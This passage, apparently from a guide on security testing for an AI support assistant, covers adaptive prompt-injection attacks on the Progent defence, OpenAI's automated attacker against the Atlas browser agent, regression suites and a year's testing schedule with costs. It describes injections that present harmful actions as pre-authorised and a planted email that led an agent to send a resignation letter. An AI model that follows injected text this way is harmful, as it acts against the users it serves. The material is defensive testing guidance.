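A June 2026 paper proposes a harder test in which the attacker knows the rules and can optimise the injected text, forge labels that show where data came from, persuade a person to approve an action, or leak information through side effects such as error messages. The testers measure attack success, completed tasks, approval requests and extra computation.

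For the first run, the researchers chose Progent, an open-source program that uses ordinary code to check every tool call against a set of rules. But a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading what a tool returned. The researchers wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it.

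The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rule writer. It covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications and was run three times. The last two columns show the share of user tasks that the agent completed during the standard attack.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, new attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
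|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate by about five sixths, and the attack written to defeat it did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording aimed at the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent.

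The attack was adaptive only in that its writers knew the defence. They used one template and did not revise it after failures, so this first run covered a small part of what they proposed. They also did not try attacks that use only permitted actions, which they name as the next experiment. Those attacks are the most relevant to the support assistant, because it has to be able to email the address on a ticket.

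Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the email and calendar application, it halved the number of completed tasks, although none of the attacks worked there even without it. A stronger model might write better rules so that fewer tasks fail, but the researchers didn't test that. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

The support assistant does the same few jobs every day, so people can write its rules once and no model needs to loosen them after reading a ticket. That would remove the part of Progent that the researchers attacked, as well as most of the extra model calls.

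### Retesting a repair

Once the developers have repaired the PDF flaw, the testers replay the original file. Ten clean runs would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because an attack with a 12% success rate would fail ten times in a row 28% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. The testers need 24 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or about 60 if the true success rate was at the bottom of the confidence interval.

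The replay shows only that the old PDF no longer works. The testers should next give the attacking tool that PDF and a description of the repair, and let it write new versions. For a priority scenario, they could use the same 30 campaigns of 20 attempts as the original test. If the repair changed permissions, they should also send the forbidden lookup straight to the gateway and try every other tool that returns customer data.

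Testers should finish the retest with ordinary support tickets. A detector that now reads attachments may block a customer's scanned receipt, and a developer who gets complaints about this may quietly turn the detector off again.

The PDF then goes into the regression suite, a stored collection of past successful attacks that the company reruns after every change. Each entry needs the attack, its entry point, its detection rule, its technique and its past success rate. The suite should also include harmless tickets and the forbidden gateway calls. Without the harmless tickets, a release that breaks the assistant completely would get a perfect score.

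Different changes call for different tests:

| Event | What to test first |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a fallback model | The whole suite, then adaptive attacks on the priority scenarios |
| Edited system prompt or detector setting | The whole suite, with extra harmless tickets |
| New tool or wider permission | Direct calls to the gateway, then new scenarios that use the tool |
| New data source | Attacks sent through the source's full route into the model |
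| Newly published attack | A version rewritten for the company's own tickets and tools |
| Incident | The attack as reconstructed from the logs, then variations on it |

An incident also calls for a search of old logs, since the same attacker may have succeeded earlier without anybody noticing.

The company also needs to test at fixed intervals, not only after these events, because a vendor can change a model without changing its name, a colleague can widen a permission without telling the testers, and attackers improve even if the application stays the same. Scheduled tests catch some of the problems that event-triggered tests miss. If they keep finding such problems, the company can shorten the interval.

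### The Atlas browser and constant testing

OpenAI goes further and treats testing as ongoing work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests Atlas, a browser whose built-in agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The agent reads text from strangers on almost every page, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank.

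OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. Like GPT-Red, this attacker tests each injection in a simulation and revises it after seeing the agent's reasoning and actions. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it. The company also looks for changes outside the model, such as better monitoring or different safety instructions. When it sees real attackers use a technique, it puts that technique through the same process. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a model trained on recently discovered attacks.

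OpenAI does not say how many attacks it found, how long a repair took or how far the success rate fell, so its account is evidence that the process exists but not of how well it works. Six months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had got Atlas and other AI browsers to bypass their guardrails. Nobody knows how many attacks would have worked without the testing, so this does not show that it was useless. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

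The account gives no cost either. The closest available measure is the scale of GPT-Red's training, which was on the scale of a major model's reinforcement learning stage. That leaves out staff, retraining the defended models and repairs made outside those models. OpenAI still uses people alongside automation. In November 2026, it was preparing another security sprint in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would attack its systems.

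OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check each confirmation request carefully and give narrow instructions. Each of these precautions makes the agent less convenient to use.

An ordinary company can't retrain its model every time an attack works, but it can copy the rest of the cycle. An automated tool attacks a test copy of the application every month, and a developer repairs what it finds and adds the successful attacks to the regression suite. For the support assistant, the model fees for this are small. Developer time for repairs is scarce, and testing more often than the developers can respond mostly produces a longer list of open findings.

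### When the suite gets old

Suppose attacks from the regression suite succeed 8% of the time in January and 2% in December. The assistant may have become more secure, the developers may have tuned the detector to those particular attacks, or the model's vendor may have trained on similar ones. A broken detection rule would also lower the rate.

Replaying an old collection of attacks can give misleading results. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, and none worked (the one apparent success was a grading error). When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, some succeeded, though fewer than 4%. GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than most of the contest's participants, so the difference isn't due only to the age of the old attacks. Still, a company that only replayed the old attacks would have reported a success rate of zero.

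To separate the age of the attacks from the security of the application, testers can run both old and new attacks on both releases. With invented figures for the support assistant, the result might be:

| Attack set | January release | December release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stored attacks | 8% | 2% |
| 100 new attacks | 15% | 14% |

The December release resists the stored attacks much better but is about as vulnerable to new ones as before. A company that used only the stored attacks would wrongly report that the success rate had fallen by three quarters. If it replaced the suite in December and compared the new result with January's, it would wrongly report that the rate had risen from 8% to 14%.

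This comparison requires a working copy of the old release. The company should therefore run each new batch of attacks on the old model version before retiring it, because the vendor may soon withdraw it. If the old version is already gone, the company should start a new series of results and mark the break on the chart. Readers could see that the test conditions had changed Claude Opus 5's score only because Anthropic reported results on both versions of Gray Swan's benchmark.

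The judge also has to stay the same between rounds. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak benchmark in 2025 that uses identical evaluators to measure the share of acceptable answers with and without an attack, and reports the difference. If the company has to change its judge, it can have the new judge rate the stored transcripts from the previous round. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts then comes from the change of judge.

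The MLCommons benchmark uses publicly known attacks, so it can age just as a company's own suite can. For the support assistant, testers can keep 40 stored attacks unchanged for a year, add a batch of new ones each month and report the rate for each group separately. At the end of the year, they choose a new set of 40 and run it once alongside the old one. They should keep the retired attacks and replay them whenever the model changes, because a new model may be vulnerable to attacks its predecessor resisted.

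### One year for the support assistant

The schedule below assumes that the lookup and refund limits hold, so the assistant has medium criticality. It uses the earlier price of five cents per run and assumes three unplanned changes and five repairs after each full round.

| When | What happens | Runs in the year | Model fees | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 40 stored attacks, five runs each, and 50 harmless tickets | 13,000 | $650 | 6 |
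| Every month | Ten new attacks, 20 runs each | 2,400 | $120 | 6 |
| January, April, July, October | Forbidden calls to the gateway and a check of all permissions | None | None | 4 |
| March | Full round by another team in the company | 3,600 | $180 | 10 |
| April | Retest of the March repairs | 3,300 | $165 | 3 |
| September | Full round by an outside firm | 3,600 | $180 | 10 |
| October | Retest of the September repairs | 3,300 | $165 | 3 |
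| After each major change | Adaptive attacks on 12 scenarios | About 4,800 | $240 | 6 |
| December | New stored set, review of accepted risks and next year's plan | None | None | 2 |
| Total | | About 34,000 | $1,700 | 50 |

A full round consists of 600 attempts on each of five priority scenarios and ten on each of 60 others. For each repair, the testers replay the original attack 60 times and make 600 new attempts. The March round should include a night-time drill to measure how long staff take to respond to an alert.

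Suppose the PDF attack started working again at its old rate of 12%. With five runs per attack each week, the company would have a 47% chance of catching it within one week and a 92% chance within four weeks. The company can run the attacks with the worst consequences more often to catch them sooner.

At an assumed $1,000 per staff day, labor costs $50,000, about 30 times as much as the model fees, so reducing the number of runs would save almost nothing. If the company had to halve the budget, it could replace the outside firm's round with a shorter one on the two worst scenarios and run the monthly attacks quarterly instead. It should keep the gateway checks, which take four days a year, and the retests, which are the only way to know whether the repairs worked.

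The testing dates should change when the assistant changes. If the vendor releases a new model in August, the testers should run the adaptive attacks before the company switches to it and the full September round after the switch. If the company decides in May to let the assistant read spreadsheets, the testers need to attack that channel before customers can use it, rather than wait for the September round.
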